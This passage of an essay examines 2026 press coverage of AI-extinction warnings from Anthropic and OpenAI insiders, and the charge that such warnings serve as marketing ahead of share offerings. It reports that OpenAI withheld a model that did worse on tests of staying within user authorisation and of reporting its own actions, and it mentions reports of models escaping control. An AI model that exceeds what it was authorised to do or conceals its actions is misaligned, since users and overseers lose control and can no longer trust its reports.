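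The post had more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. It concluded that the argument had changed less than the number of people it reached.

Tom's Hardware treated the news with a mixture of alarm and mockery. The headline of its story, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, opened with the danger and attributed the estimate to an Anthropic safety researcher. The subheading said the odds were slightly lower than those of the New York Jets reaching the playoffs. A study that counted danger words would classify the story as alarming, though many readers would have noticed the joke. This doesn't show how Ars Technica handled the same news, and Edwards was no longer there to write about it.

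### The marketing charge in 2026

Critics renewed the suspicion that had followed the extinction statement, and the companies' plans to sell shares to the public gave them a much better case than in 2023. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own offering, reportedly at more than $1 trillion.

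Richard Seymour argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that insiders who warn that their products could end humanity are presenting their own work as supremely important and worthy of unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, allowed that the risks might be real. But he thought talk of extinction helped to sell the technology, "intentional or not", because customers and investors would assume that such a dangerous technology must also be very powerful.

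Some investors confirmed that the mechanism could work. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that if AI is so dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. He also thought a company promoting a share offering would want the attention. But Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said opinion among investors was "all over the map" and that some feared the White House might respond by taking a stake in the company, diluting theirs.

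All this establishes a motive for the companies but not for Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and so gained nothing from a higher valuation. He might have wanted fame or influence, but he gave up the equity that, in the simplest version of the charge, he was trying to inflate. Hubinger and Marks had not resigned, so their position is less clear, although "we do not yet have a plan" is an unlikely way to attract prospective shareholders.

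The beliefs also predate the share offerings. Nolan cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) drew on months of conversations with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and described them as sounding "increasingly spooked". That is an impression, and insiders can frighten one another, but one would not expect it from a publicity campaign.

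On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave critics something else to explain. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the tests concerned staying within what a user had authorised and reporting what it had done.

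OpenAI's decision to hold the model back counts slightly against a purely commercial explanation, because a company interested only in sales would have been tempted to release it in October as planned and advertise its power. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, since businesses do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and conceals the fact. Nolan also reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than the Astra version then on public release. The two tests measured faults well short of an attempt to take over the world.

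*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a discussion among TechCrunch's editors. Kirsten Korosec suggested that reports of models escaping control might unintentionally show off the models' capability, even when the people making the reports were sincerely worried. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents did not look like polished publicity and gave the impression that the companies had not fully mastered their own models. Both could be right. Resignations do not refute Korosec's point, because it concerns the effect of a warning and not the intention behind it. For the same reason, her point has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

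According to SiliconANGLE, the investor Azeem Azhar proposed that Anthropic should list the risk of extinction in its prospectus as a test of its sincerity. Leaving the risk out would embarrass a company whose staff talk about it so openly, but including it would prove little, since companies routinely list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Sincere witnesses and uncertain forecasts

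In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argued that journalists had hardly questioned where the September claims came from because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He described a BBC interview in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." The September claims had reached the public through company insiders, as the extinction statement had in Ars Technica's headline about OpenAI executives, and Ball worried that audiences would treat the insiders' job titles as proof.

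Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, distinguished the extinction forecast from insiders' belief in it, which the coverage often did not. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejected the idea of extinction by 2030 and complained that constant attention to it had made matters worse. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought him well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence of that belief, but much weaker evidence for the forecast, which depends on what future systems will be able to do and whether anyone can control them. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was also a personal estimate, with no published calculation behind it.

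Sebastian Benthall, who supports regulating AI, asked what exactly the danger was. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he defined risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. If people fear that AI will help someone design a deadly virus, he argued, the immediate hazard is the virus, and governments should be spending urgently on public health as well as worrying about AI. The formula also gives a reason to worry about AI, because a system that makes such a virus easier to design raises the probability of the hazard. Benthall accepted that any rules against creating such a virus should also cover AI agents.
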